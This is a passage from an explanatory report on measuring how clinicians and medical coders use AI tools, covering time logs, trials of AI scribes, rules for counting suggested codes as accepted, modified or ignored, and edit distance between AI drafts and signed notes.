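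The exposure figure is also only an upper limit on the time the coder spent reading the suggestions. The list was on screen for 236 seconds, but the coder may have read only its first line, or may not have looked at it until the search for "colitis" had gone wrong. Selecting a suggestion is good evidence that the coder saw it, but the coder may have rejected an unselected suggestion or never seen it.

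A web page can detect when the user switches to another tab, so a study can log each departure and return. The researcher then knows that the coder left, but not whether they were consulting the code book or reading the news. Chomutare and colleagues instead asked participants to finish in one sitting and to quit if anything disrupted them. But participants used their own devices at a time that suited them, so nobody could see whether they followed these instructions.

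### Anonymous participants

The Easy-ICD researchers collected no names or IP addresses. Browser cookies tracked each participant's progress and limited repeat submissions, but a person can delete cookies or use a second device. Chomutare and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have completed the study more than once. They considered the risk low because the participants were practising professionals whom they had asked to take part once.

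Some people may have taken part twice because of how they were recruited. The invitation offered two cinema tickets, and because the researchers couldn't tell who had finished, they sent reminders to everyone on the mailing list, including people who had already taken part. A returning participant would have seen all 20 notes before and would probably have been faster the second time. One such person among the six coders in the smaller group would have supplied a sixth of that group's data.

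Anonymity was still a reasonable choice, since some coders saw the trial as a test of their normal work. A single-use entry code would have protected them just as well. Someone outside the research team sends each invited coder a random code, the software accepts each code once, and the researchers never see the list that links codes to people. Researchers can also use the code to connect one person's sessions, which they must do in any study longer than one sitting.

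### Three ways to run the clock

Chomutare and colleagues timed each note by the clicks on "Next". The recorded time includes everything the coder does between two clicks, such as reading, thinking or taking a phone call. This method suits a web trial in which the screen shows all the information the coder needs, because the coder does no relevant work elsewhere.

Dai and colleagues report that the clock in Kaohsiung started when the coder opened the coding interface and stopped when the coder clicked the save button. Hospital coders can read the patient's record before they open that interface, and the log misses any work they do beforehand. If coders read the record first when working manually but opened the interface at once when they expected suggestions, manual coding would look faster than it was, and the trial would understate the time the AI saved. If they did the opposite, the trial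 would overstate it. A log of when each coder first opened the patient's record would show whether either happened.

Studies of AI scribes mostly use audit logs, the records of user actions that hospital record systems routinely keep. American privacy rules require these logs, as *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains, so researchers can study thousands of clinicians without installing anything. Vendors of record systems calculate "active time" from the logged actions. Epic, a large American vendor, stops counting after five seconds without activity. Its competitor Cerner counts a minute as active if it contains more than 15 keystrokes, 3 mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. Cerner also counts periods in which logged events are less than 45 seconds apart, according to a November 2022 correction to a review that had omitted this.

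That review, *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* by Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), covers 58 articles that measured active use. Only 34 of them explained what counted as active or cited an article that did. Readers of the other 24 can't tell what activity the reported times include.

The rules give very different times even for the invented note. By Easy-ICD's rule it took 238 seconds. If gaps of 45 seconds or more don't count, the long pause is excluded and 88 seconds remain. If the clock stops five seconds after each of the coder's actions, only 30 seconds remain. A real record system would probably also register scrolling and mouse movement, which would raise the 30 seconds, but not to anything close to 238.

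A short time-out excludes silent reading as well as breaks. This is a particular problem in studies of AI scribes, which replace typing with reading. Suppose a doctor types a note for four minutes without pausing, and the system credits all 240 seconds. With a scribe, the same doctor reads the draft for three minutes, scrolling every 15 seconds, and then types corrections for 30 seconds. This takes 210 seconds, but the system credits only 90: 5 seconds for each of the 12 scrolls, plus 30 for the typing. A real saving of 30 seconds is therefore recorded as 150. The size of this bias depends on how often people use the mouse while they read.

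### One phone call, three averages

A rule without a time-out has the opposite problem, because a single interruption can distort the result. For example, a coder might finish ten notes in 60, 75, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130, 143 and 192 seconds. If the phone rings during the 100-second note and the coder talks for ten minutes, the log records 700 seconds for that note. The trimmed mean in this example leaves out the shortest and longest times.

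| | Without the call | With the call |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 s | 170 s |
| Median | 105 s | 115 s |
| Trimmed mean | 106 s | 117.5 s |

The phone call raises the mean by more than half, but the median and the trimmed mean by only about a tenth. If the call had come during the longest note, neither the median nor the trimmed mean would have changed.

Trimming works only if interruptions affect a smaller share of records than the researcher removes. Dai and colleagues dropped the slowest 2.5% and the fastest 2.5% of their records, about 270 at each end. If calls or questions from colleagues had interrupted one record in twenty, about half of the interrupted records would have stayed in even if they were the slowest of all. Trimming also discards records that took a long time because they were difficult, though a hospital still has to pay someone to code them.

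The median can miss a change that affects only a minority of patients. In the emergency department that Preiksaitis and colleagues studied, doctors spent a median of zero seconds per patient on documentation after their shift, both with and without the AI scribe, because most patients required no work after the shift. Using a statistical model that estimates means, they found an increase of 9.1 seconds with the scribe (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 15.3). The mean is the right measure of total workload, provided that the researchers have dealt with idle time first.

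Even when idle time is excluded, mean times can mislead if the two conditions contain different work. Chomutare and colleagues report a mean of 242.6 seconds per note without the tool and 147 with it, a difference of 96 seconds. These means appear to combine long and short notes. If so, 90 of the 150 notes coded without the tool were long, compared with 60 of the 150 coded with it, and part of the difference is due to note length. The standard deviation without the tool was 192.3 seconds, almost as large as the mean, which is typical when a few times are very long. Chomutare and colleagues therefore had good reason to base their main result on a test that is less sensitive to outliers.

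### Checking the log against an observer

The standard way to validate a log is a time-motion study, in which an observer with a stopwatch follows people at work. Researchers seldom run one alongside a log. *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses*, a review of how studies measure documentation time, counts 28 studies that used logs and only two that combined several ways of collecting data.

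*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* contains one of the more useful checks of audit-log times. Observers at Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, noted when staff reached each stage of 101 patient visits, and the researchers compared these notes with the log. On average the two agreed to within a minute at each stage, such as when the doctor logged in or out, but individual visits varied much more. For the doctor's log-off, the standard deviation was about six times the average difference.

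This supports using an audit log to establish when something started and ended, but it doesn't validate active time, which depends on what the person did in between. A scribe study would need an observer to time how long clinicians read and edit, with and without the scribe, to show whether the log undercounts one kind of work more than the other.

Observation is slow and expensive. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers timed nine clinicians through 169 consultations, 78 of them with the scribe, while the largest study based on audit logs covers more than 180,000 months of clinicians' work. Clinicians may also check a draft more carefully than usual when they are being watched. A sensible design combines a large log-based study with a small observed sample from the same clinics, to estimate the error in times calculated from the log.

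### Randomised trials of AI scribes

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomised 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). One group received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another received the scribe Nabla, and a control group worked as usual. The allocation balanced the groups on earlier writing time, burnout scores and clinic days per week. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

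The main outcome was the change in the logarithm of the time spent writing a note. A difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio of times, so a difference of −0.10 means about 9.5% less time. Logarithms also reduce the weight of very long times. In the example of the ten notes, the phone call raises the ordinary mean by 55% but the average calculated from logarithms by only 21%.

Physicians using Nabla reduced their writing time by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The reduction with DAX was 1.7% (95% confidence interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase). DAX may therefore save no time, or it may save nearly as much as Nabla. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares the products directly and puts Nabla 7.8% ahead, but the interval runs from 0.1% to 15.5%, so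 this is weak evidence for preferring one to the other.

UCLA Health's press release, *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, gives the times behind the percentages. The average time per note fell from 4:30 to 3:49 (minutes and seconds) with Nabla, and from 4:22 to 4:04 in the control group, which had no scribe. Without the control group, a before-and-after study would have attributed the full 41-second drop to Nabla. Subtracting the control group's 18-second drop over the same months leaves a difference of 23 seconds.

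Most of the notes behind this average involved no AI. Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla's whole effect came from the visits in which physicians used it, it would save 23 seconds / 0.295, or about 78 seconds per note, in those visits. This is only a rough estimate of what the scribe may save when used, because physicians chose which visits to use it in. The 9.5% figure is a better guide to what happens when a hospital makes a scribe available.

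The Wisconsin trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all participants start without the tool and groups of them switch to it at staggered times, in random order, until all have it. Afshar and Baumann randomised 66 clinicians into three waves. According to the trial's protocol paper, *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the hospital couldn't have introduced the scribe to everyone at once, so staggering had little downside. While the later waves waited, clinicians with and without the scribe were working in the same weeks. The statistical model also had a separate term for each period, a kind of adjustment the Kaohsiung analysis lacked.

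The Wisconsin clinicians used the scribe much more than those at UCLA, for a median of 71% of notes. They had all agreed in advance to use it, and the trial was open only to clinicians with at least 20 visits a week. Time was a secondary outcome after burnout and professional fulfilment. According to the medical news site Consultant360, the published paper reports a saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) of documentation per day. UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, rounds this up to 30 minutes.

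Afshar and Baumann converted each clinician's times to an eight-hour workday so that full-time and part-time staff were comparable, but they found that this magnified small irregularities. For example, a clinician who sees patients for one hour and then writes notes for 90 minutes has a converted documentation time of 12 hours a day. When the researchers removed the highest 0.5% of values for time in notes, the saving was still 0.34 hours (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.43). The saving in work outside normal hours was less robust. Without the highest 3% of values, it was 0.19 hours (confidence interval 0 to 0.38) and no longer statistically significant.

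### The five-hospital study

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received a scribe. They didn't randomise anyone. At four of the five sites, clinicians decided for themselves whether to take the scribe. The researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change among adopters with the change among everyone else:

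effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

The unadjusted figures for documentation, in hours per eight hours of scheduled patient time, are

(2.57 − 2.68) − (2.66 − 2.55) = −0.11 − 0.11 = −0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes.

The full model also accounts for the number of visits, fixed differences between clinicians and changes from month to month. It gives 16.0 minutes (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3), a reduction of about 10%.

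In the unadjusted figures, about half of the effect comes from clinicians without a scribe, whose documentation time went up. The share is approximate because the "after" period begins when the first clinician at a site received the tool, so it includes months in which many later adopters were still waiting. Counting this half as an effect of the scribe assumes that adopters' documentation time would have risen just as much without it. Rotenstein and colleagues show that the two groups mostly followed similar trends before adoption, which supports the assumption, but they can't exclude that people who volunteer for a scribe are also changing their habits in other ways.

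The 16 minutes are a saving per eight hours of scheduled appointments, so a clinician with four hours of appointments in a day would save about eight minutes. The figure is often misquoted as a saving per day, including in *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, one of the five institutions.

Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes (9.1 to 17.7), a little less than documentation time did. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the system, such as answering messages or reviewing documentation for accuracy. Time outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis but was in some alternative analyses.

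The researchers counted clinicians as adopters from the day they got access to the scribe, whether or not they ever used it. Some vendors couldn't supply usage data, so actual use is unknown for 452 adopters. The analysis by intensity of use seems to place these 452 in the "low or medium use" group, because that group has 1,232 members and only 780 adopters had measured use below 50%. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation, compared with 9.8 minutes for the rest. Clinicians who benefit most have the most reason to keep using the scribe, so a reluctant clinician might not save 27 minutes by using it more.

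Preiksaitis and colleagues had better data on use because they could identify which notes contained text from the scribe. These notes came from 18.2% of 10,344 emergency visits at Stanford. Documentation during the shift took 72.6 seconds less for these visits (63.8 to 81.4), close to the rough estimate of 78 seconds for Nabla. But the doctors chose when to use the scribe, and they chose it for younger and less seriously ill patients. The model adjusts for age and severity, but not for whether the doctor expected a simple visit.

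Two of their tests address this worry. In one, they randomly reshuffled which of each doctor's visits counted as scribe visits, and the effect vanished. This rules out chance. It doesn't rule out selection, though they suggest it does, because the reshuffling also breaks any link between the scribe and easy patients. The other test is more informative. If scribe visits were easier, doctors should also have spent less time on tasks the scribe doesn't help with, such as entering orders, and they mostly didn't.

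The randomised evidence shows smaller savings than some earlier studies. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, which had a control group but no randomisation, clinicians who piloted a scribe spent 15.9% less time in notes per appointment. A hospital that offers its clinicians a scribe can reasonably expect documentation time to fall by around 10%, with the largest savings among those who use it often. All these figures rely on active time, and it is uncertain how well that measure captures reading.

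### Why a shorter time doesn't show how people checked

Suppose two coders each take three minutes to code a note without AI and one minute with it. With AI, one goes straight to the sentence relevant to each suggestion, confirms the code and scans the rest of the note for missing diagnoses. The other accepts the first two codes and spends the rest of the minute on a text message. Their logs can be identical, and a trial would report the same two-minute saving for both. A longer time doesn't prove that a coder was careful either, as the ten-minute phone call shows.

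A log can sometimes show that a full check didn't take place. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the average long note in the Easy-ICD study, at 307 words, takes about 77 seconds to read. Coders with the tool finished a quarter of the long notes in 76.5 seconds or less. Without the tool, they finished the fastest quarter in 174 seconds or less. So some coders probably didn't read every word when they had a list of suggestions. However, the fastest times may be for the shorter notes in this group, and an experienced coder can safely skip routine passages. Accuracy on the long notes was no lower with the tool than without it.

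The same question matters more for drafts from a scribe, because the errors end up in the patient's record. The UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health. A physician who overlooks an omission finishes sooner than one who notices it and adds the missing symptom, so missed errors make a scribe look more efficient. Preiksaitis and colleagues suggest that doctors in Stanford's emergency department may have spent the extra nine seconds after the shift reviewing drafts. That review would reduce the tool's measured time savings.

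## Counting suggested codes as accepted, modified or ignored

Interaction logs record clicks and times, and researchers then apply a rule to label each suggested code "accepted", "modified" or "ignored". Two reasonable rules can produce very different acceptance rates from the same clicks, so readers need to know both the rule and the denominator to interpret a published rate.

### Five labels for a suggestion

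The unit is one suggestion on one note. It counts once, even if the coder closes the note and later sees the same list again. These rules suit most coding tools:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Never displayed | The model produced the code, but it never appeared on the coder's screen |
| Accepted | The coder selected the suggested code or left it in place, and the saved record contains it |
| Modified | The coder saved a closely related code instead |
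| Rejected | The coder dismissed or deleted the suggestion and saved no closely related code |
| Ignored | The suggestion was on screen, the coder did nothing with it, and the saved record contains neither it nor a close relative |

By these rules, the coder in the invented appendicitis log accepted K35.80 and K52.9 and ignored the other three suggestions. The log doesn't support reporting those three as "rejected", because the coder may never have looked at them. All totals exclude suggestions that the software never displayed, since nobody had a chance to respond to them.

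### A neighbouring code, a deleted code and a code found by search

If the tool suggests K14.9, the code for an unspecified disease of the tongue, and the coder saves the neighbouring code K14.8, "modified" is the best label. "Ignored" would hide the fact that the tool identified the right organ, and "accepted" would hide the coder's correction. There is some evidence that such cases are common. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), expert reviewers found that the model frequently captured the right clinical intent even when the exact code was wrong.

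Researchers have to decide beforehand how close a code must be to count as a neighbour. McErlean, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, faced a similar choice when they compared the diagnoses doctors recorded at a London hospital with the hospital's billing codes. They first accepted any pair from the same ICD-10 block, a group of related categories, and then repeated the analysis accepting only pairs with the same first three characters. The stricter rule is safer for counting modified suggestions. Diseases of the tongue (K14) are in the same block as tooth decay (K02), so the looser rule would count them as neighbours.

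The looser rule can also lead to miscounts when a list contains several related codes. The appendicitis list included K37, unspecified appendicitis, which is in the same block as K35.80. The coder accepted K35.80 unchanged, but a program could also count K37 as having been modified to K35.80. To prevent this, the program should match identical codes first and use each saved code for only one match.

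Even with a good definition, classifying a code as "modified" is partly guesswork. Coders can't edit the codes in a pick list, so one who is offered K14.9 and saves K14.8 may have started from the suggestion or may never have read it. The order of events helps distinguish these cases. Selecting K14.9 and then replacing it is clearly a modification, whereas going straight to the search box is weaker evidence that the suggestion played any part.

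A coder may also select a suggestion and delete it later, which counts as accepted if the researcher counts clicks and rejected if the researcher looks at the saved record. Software companies face the same problem with tools that suggest program code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions from a company whose log separately records whether the programmer accepted the suggestion and what the programmer changed in it before the tool produced its next one. A clinical coding study can likewise store the coder's first response and the state of the code when the coder saves the record. The results still depend on when observation stops, because in a hospital where a supervisor reviews the codes before billing, an accepted suggestion can be removed after the coder has finished.

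The third difficult case is a suggested code that the coder finds through search. One coder might see K52.9 on the list, type "colitis" into the search box to check it, and pick K52.9 from the results. Another might run the same search and pick the same code without looking at the list. The log shows the same clicks for both, and both saved records match the suggestion. These codes are best reported separately, as matches found through search, because counting them as accepted suggestions may overstate the tool's role and leaving them out may understate it. In the Easy-ICD protocol, Chomutare and colleagues also planned to let participants use any outside search tool, so a coder could have checked a suggestion without the log recording it.

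### What doing nothing means

When a coder does nothing, suggestions in a pick list count as ignored, but codes that the software filled in beforehand count as accepted. For example, a coder might open the appendicitis record and click "save" without reading anything. With the pick list, the acceptance rate is 0 out of 5 and the record has no codes, which somebody will probably notice. With the codes already filled in, the rate is 5 out of 5 and the record looks finished, although three of its codes don't belong there.

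The default also affects tools that write text. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, tested a program that shows the next few words of a report in grey. The radiologist accepts them by pressing Tab and rejects them by continuing to type. Typing counts as a rejection even if the radiologist didn't look at the grey words, so the count mixes rejected and ignored suggestions.

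A generous counting rule can overstate how often clinicians act on suggestions. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, a trial from 2021, tested an alert that prompted clinicians to prescribe a beta-blocker, a heart drug. It counted an alert as adopted unless the clinician dismissed it outright. By that rule, clinicians adopted 66 of the 106 alerts (62%), but they prescribed the drug after 15 of the 106 (14%).

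Software can avoid much of this ambiguity by requiring an answer. At Hospital Clínic de Barcelona, clinicians type a health problem in their own words and see up to five matching entries from SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms. They choose one or click "none of the above", which sends the text to a documentation specialist. In *From Admission to Discharge*, Asensio Blasco, Borrat Frigola and colleagues (2025) could therefore count explicit rejections of the whole list. The click alone is not enough to tell whether a clinician judged every entry wrong or was happy to let the specialist do the work.

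### Three acceptance rates from the same clicks

Suppose a coder works through 10 notes with 6 suggestions each, so the software displays 60 suggestions. Of the 20 codes the coder saves, 14 are suggestions taken unchanged, 2 are neighbours of a suggestion, and 4 come from search and are unrelated to the list. Nine of the notes contain at least one code taken from the list.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
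|---|---|---|
| What share of the suggestions did the coder accept? | 14/60 | 23% |
| What share of the saved codes came unchanged from the list? | 14/20 | 70% |
| On what share of the notes did the coder use the list? | 9/10 | 90% |

Another 2 suggestions (3%) count as modified and 44 (73%) as ignored. A vendor advertising the 90% and a sceptic quoting the 23% would both be correct. The 23% reflects how much the coder has to read to find something useful. The 70% is the best guide to how much of the finished record came from the AI. The 90% is the least informative, because a note counts if the coder accepted just one suggested code, even if they had to find all the others alone.

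The 23% rate is low mainly because the list is long. The coder saved 20 codes, so even with perfect suggestions the rate could not have exceeded 20/60, or 33%. In general, the maximum rate is the number of codes the notes need divided by the number of suggestions displayed, as long as no note needs more codes than its list contains. Easy-ICD showed five to seven suggestions, so the maximum for a note that needs one code is between 14% and 20%.

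Longer lists lower the acceptance rate further. The Taiwanese tool that Chen and colleagues tested returns 20 diagnosis codes, which include 87% of the correct ones. If a record needs five codes, the list contains about 4.35 of them on average, so a coder who makes no mistakes accepts about 22% of the suggestions. A coder who accepted half the list would have a much higher acceptance rate, but at least five of the ten accepted codes would be wrong.

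Dividing the 23% by its 33% ceiling gives 70%, the same as the share of saved codes that came from the list. That share is therefore better for comparing tools with lists of different lengths. But it does not account for the time a coder spends reading useless suggestions, so a study should also report the length of the list.

### Counting only the suggestions that got an answer

Some researchers leave out ignored suggestions and calculate

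accepted / (accepted + rejected).

If the list in the example has a "dismiss" button and the coder uses it for 10 of the 44 unused suggestions, the rate is 14/24, or 58%. This avoids counting unread suggestions as wrong, but the result depends on how consistently the coder dismisses unwanted suggestions. A coder who accepts the same 14 codes and never uses the button has a rate of 100%, as does every coder who accepts anything from a list without a dismiss button. The measure works best when the software requires a response to each suggestion. Otherwise, studies should report the number of unanswered suggestions alongside the rate.

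In the chest X-ray study, Pellegrini and colleagues counted every displayed suggestion as either accepted or rejected, and report an acceptance rate of 59%. The three radiologists' rates were 68%, 66% and 41%. These seem to be averages of the rates for individual reports, which would give a report with two suggestions as much weight as one with twenty. The third radiologist accepted 2.70 suggestions per report and rejected 5.25, so the rate across all of that radiologist's suggestions is 34%. The software also logged modifications, but the published results include only acceptances and rejections.

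Acceptance rates also depend on whether the user asked for the suggestion. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, cite the CoAuthor experiment, in which writers accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they requested from a language model. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of GitHub Copilot, which suggests program code without being asked, in which developers rejected about 70% of suggestions. Essay writing and programming are different tasks, but people who request help are more likely to want it. The CoAuthor writers still wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves, so users can accept most suggestions even when the AI contributes a modest share of the text.

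### Published counts in coding and diagnosis prompts

Few studies of diagnosis coding publish what happened to each suggestion, so the closest evidence comes from tools that prompt doctors to record a diagnosis or describe it more precisely. *Assessment of Real-Time Natural Language Processing for Improving Diagnostic Specificity* (2025) is a crossover trial with 18 hospitalists, doctors who treat inpatients. While they wrote their notes, a program called Dragon Medical Advisor flagged diagnoses too vague to code well. Each group worked for eight weeks with the program and eight without it.

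The trial's main result is the number of queries that documentation staff sent back to the doctors, which measures a consequence of the advice rather than its acceptance. There were 29% fewer queries with the program, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% fewer to 39% more, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction. The doctors also said they had become better at predicting such queries, and this improvement persisted after they no longer had the program. If they had learned to write more precise diagnoses, the doctors who started with the program would have kept some of its benefit in their second period, and the trial would have understated the program's effect.

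This kind of learning also complicates any count of acceptances. If a doctor has learned to name the type of heart failure before the program prompts for it, the program makes no suggestion, and the log does not record its influence on the note.

In the Barcelona study, clinicians chose the first suggestion for 54.6% of 117,147 entries over six months in 2024, one of the other suggestions for 24.8%, and none for 20.6%. They thus accepted a suggestion for 79% of entries. Each entry had up to five suggestions and clinicians could choose only one, so they may have accepted as few as 16% of the suggestions displayed.

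Some entries are missing from these figures. The hospital recorded 118,534 health problems in the same period, a difference of about 1%. Asensio Blasco and colleagues attribute this to connection faults that sometimes prevented the system from logging a choice and to problems that bypassed the list. They do not explain a larger gap between the 93,082 times clinicians selected a suggestion and the 87,973 problems the hospital counts as coded by clinicians with the tool. Later deletions or corrections could account for some of the 5,109 missing selections, which is a good reason to publish both the first response and the final state.

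MiADE, the London tool, reads a doctor's note when the doctor saves it and suggests diagnoses for the structured part of the record. It works only for doctors who switch it on. In outpatient clinics, they accepted 155 of the first 719 suggestions, or 21.6%. The developers then changed the filter so that the tool stopped suggesting symptoms and read only paragraphs under a relevant heading, such as "Problem list". After that, doctors accepted 274 of 356 suggestions, or 77.0%.

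The new filter probably removed many poor suggestions, but the rise in acceptance from 22% to 77% may have other causes. About 5.6 clinicians a week used the tool in its first five weeks, but only 1.4 a week did afterwards, and those who remained may have been the ones who liked its suggestions most. The filter may also have removed useful suggestions, which wouldn't lower the acceptance rate because clinicians never saw them. A tool that suggests only the most obvious diagnosis on each note could have a high acceptance rate but be of little use.

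McErlean and colleagues also report how much clinicians used the tool, which gives context for the 77%. After its introduction, the 14 outpatient clinicians who used it recorded only 12.2% of their diagnoses through it and entered the rest in the usual way.

Hospitals that use automatic alerts for missing diagnoses report much lower acceptance rates than Barcelona. In *Automated Diagnosis Alerts to Enhance Problem List Completeness*, Shrestha, Del Vecchio and colleagues (2025) counted 20,577 alerts at two hospitals, of which doctors accepted 9.87%. An alert interrupts or accompanies other work, whereas the Barcelona clinicians had already decided to record a problem and needed a code for it. Repeating an unanswered alert also lowers the rate per alert, but not the rate per missing diagnosis. The difference between 9.87% and Barcelona's 79% is therefore weak evidence about which software makes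 better suggestions.

### Uptake and star ratings measure something else

Dai and colleagues report that the share of discharge summaries coded with AI in Kaohsiung rose to 91% by December. They call this workflow-level uptake and warn that it does not measure what coders did on individual tasks. If a coder opened a summary in one of the AI modes and discarded every suggestion, that summary would still count toward the 91%. The weekly schedule also set which mode coders were to use, so the figure partly reflects the researchers' plan. The article does not report how many suggested codes were accepted.

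Star ratings record an opinion about the suggestions. Easy-ICD's participants gave the lists an average of 4 stars out of 5 on long notes and 3.7 on short ones, but these averages cover only 55 of 150 notes. Even a complete set of ratings could not replace an acceptance count, because a coder who accepted only one of seven suggestions might still give the list five stars if that was the one code the note needed.

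Users' opinions of a tool can also differ from their measured behaviour. The radiologist with the lowest acceptance rate in the chest X-ray study rated the tool 4 out of 5 for making writing faster. That radiologist's reports took 9% longer on average with the tool, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### Would the coder have chosen the code anyway?

An experienced coder who reads "acute uncomplicated appendicitis" will probably save K35.80 whether or not the AI suggests it. If the AI does suggest it, selecting the suggestion saves some typing and counts as an acceptance, but the AI hasn't changed the record. To measure the AI's influence, researchers need to know which code the coder would have saved without the suggestion.

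They can find out by letting the software generate suggestions for everyone and hiding them from a control group:

influence = share of suggestions in the record when displayed − share in the record when hidden.

Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, tested software that looked for 12 heart, lung and blood diseases that a patient probably had but that were missing from the patient's problem list. They randomised clinicians at four American health systems. Half saw an alert suggesting the missing diagnosis, while for the other half the software logged the alert without showing it.

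Clinicians who saw the alerts added 63,777 of 288,832 missing diagnoses, or 22.1%, while those who didn't see them added 2.3%. This difference of 19.8 percentage points is strong evidence that the alerts changed what clinicians recorded, though roughly one in ten of the accepted suggestions would have entered the record without an alert. More than half of the additions were for one common condition, raised blood fats. Without it, the acceptance rate falls to 15.4%.

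The hidden alerts also show that researchers can learn little from an ignored suggestion. Wright and colleagues had designed their rules to produce few false alarms and had checked them against patient charts, so they expected clinicians to accept more than 22%. Many of the ignored suggestions were probably correct. The researchers suggest that some clinicians didn't read the alerts, or didn't consider it their job to update the list.

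The gap between acceptance and influence is likely to be much wider in diagnosis coding than in Wright's trial. Nobody in the trial had to add the missing diagnoses, so few people did it unprompted, but a coder has to code every record. In the example of the 10 notes, the coder accepted 14 of 60 suggestions, an acceptance rate of 23%. If comparable coders who never saw the lists saved 11 of the same 60 codes, the influence would be only 3/60, or 5 percentage points.

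MiADE provides a rough example from practice. After its introduction, the number of diagnoses recorded per outpatient visit rose from 0.81 to 1.03 among clinicians who used it, and from 0.60 to 0.81 among the 26 who had access but never used it. McErlean and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, so accepted suggestions may not explain the users' increase. The users may have accepted many diagnoses that they would otherwise have typed, or something else at the hospital may have encouraged everyone to record more. The clinicians chose whether to use the tool, so this comparison is much weaker than Wright's.

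A study can also ask users for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians recorded a diagnosis for each ear image, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. In 801 of the 1,300 assessments, the first diagnosis already matched the AI's. In the other 499, the clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis 395 times (79.2%).

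The clinicians' final answers agreed with the AI in up to 1,196 assessments (92%), but they adopted a diagnosis they hadn't already made in 395 (30%). Researchers could separate the two because they also had the clinicians' first answers. With these, they could also see differences between clinicians that would be less clear from overall agreement. When they initially disagreed with the AI, professors switched in 66% of cases and senior residents in 84%.

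Asking for a first answer doesn't fully isolate the effect of the AI, because people also change their minds on a second look. In this study, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis 46 times. In 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their first answer, so they moved away from its suggestion. A control group that takes a second look without the AI would show how many changes happen anyway. Asking for a first answer also adds work and makes people commit to an answer, so it suits an experiment on influence better than a trial that measures time.

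Many large datasets have neither a control group nor a record of the clinician's answer before seeing the AI's suggestions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of cases and its top suggestion in 60.9%. They could see the list when they chose. The review rightly treats the 84.2% as agreement between clinician and AI, which doesn't prove that the AI was accurate. The figure also doesn't show how often the AI changed the diagnosis.

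### The counts missing from the Easy-ICD report

According to Chomutare and colleagues, Easy-ICD's log also recorded whether the participant accepted, modified or ignored each suggestion. Their article doesn't define these labels or report how many suggestions received each. A definition of "modified" would be especially useful because participants chose whole codes from a list. The article also omits the planned count of wrong suggestions that coders adopted.

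The published accuracy figures give only a loose upper limit on how often participants adopted wrong suggestions. Participants with the tool coded 103 of 150 notes correctly. If a note counted as correct only when all its codes matched the reference, they adopted wrong suggestions on at most the other 47 notes (31%). The true number could be far lower, because a coder can also get a note wrong by omitting a code or by choosing a wrong one through search.

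The trial's raw data are in an appendix to the article, so other researchers could in principle do the count themselves. For each note, they would need the suggestions shown on screen, the codes each participant saved and the reference codes. They would also need the clicks to tell codes picked from the list apart from codes found through search. Times and correct-or-incorrect marks alone would not be enough. If the file lacks the lists of suggestions, they should be easy to supply. Twenty should be enough, because every participant coded the same 20 notes with the same frozen version of the tool.

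Researchers could also use the same design to estimate how much the list influenced coders, because one group coded each note with the list and the other coded it without. They could calculate the share of records in each group that contain each suggested code, then subtract one share from the other. The estimate would be imprecise because the groups are small and differ in nationality. But separate estimates for right and wrong suggestions would show whether the list led coders to make errors they wouldn't otherwise have made.

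## Measuring how clinicians edit AI-drafted text

The label "modified" is too coarse for a whole draft note, because it covers both a corrected comma and a complete rewrite. For prose, researchers need to measure how much of the draft changed. They can do so whenever the hospital has saved a draft-final pair, meaning the AI's draft and the text the clinician signed.

### Edit distance and the share of words kept

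Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. Researchers can count in words or in characters. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the final text. Then d(i, 0) = i, because all i words have to go, and d(0, j) = j, because all j words have to be added. Otherwise

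d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1 and d(i−1, j−1) + c,

where c is 0 if draft word i is the same as final word j, and 1 if it isn't. The three options are to delete a word, to insert one, and to keep or substitute one. A program fills in these values from the start of both texts to the end, and the last value is the edit distance.

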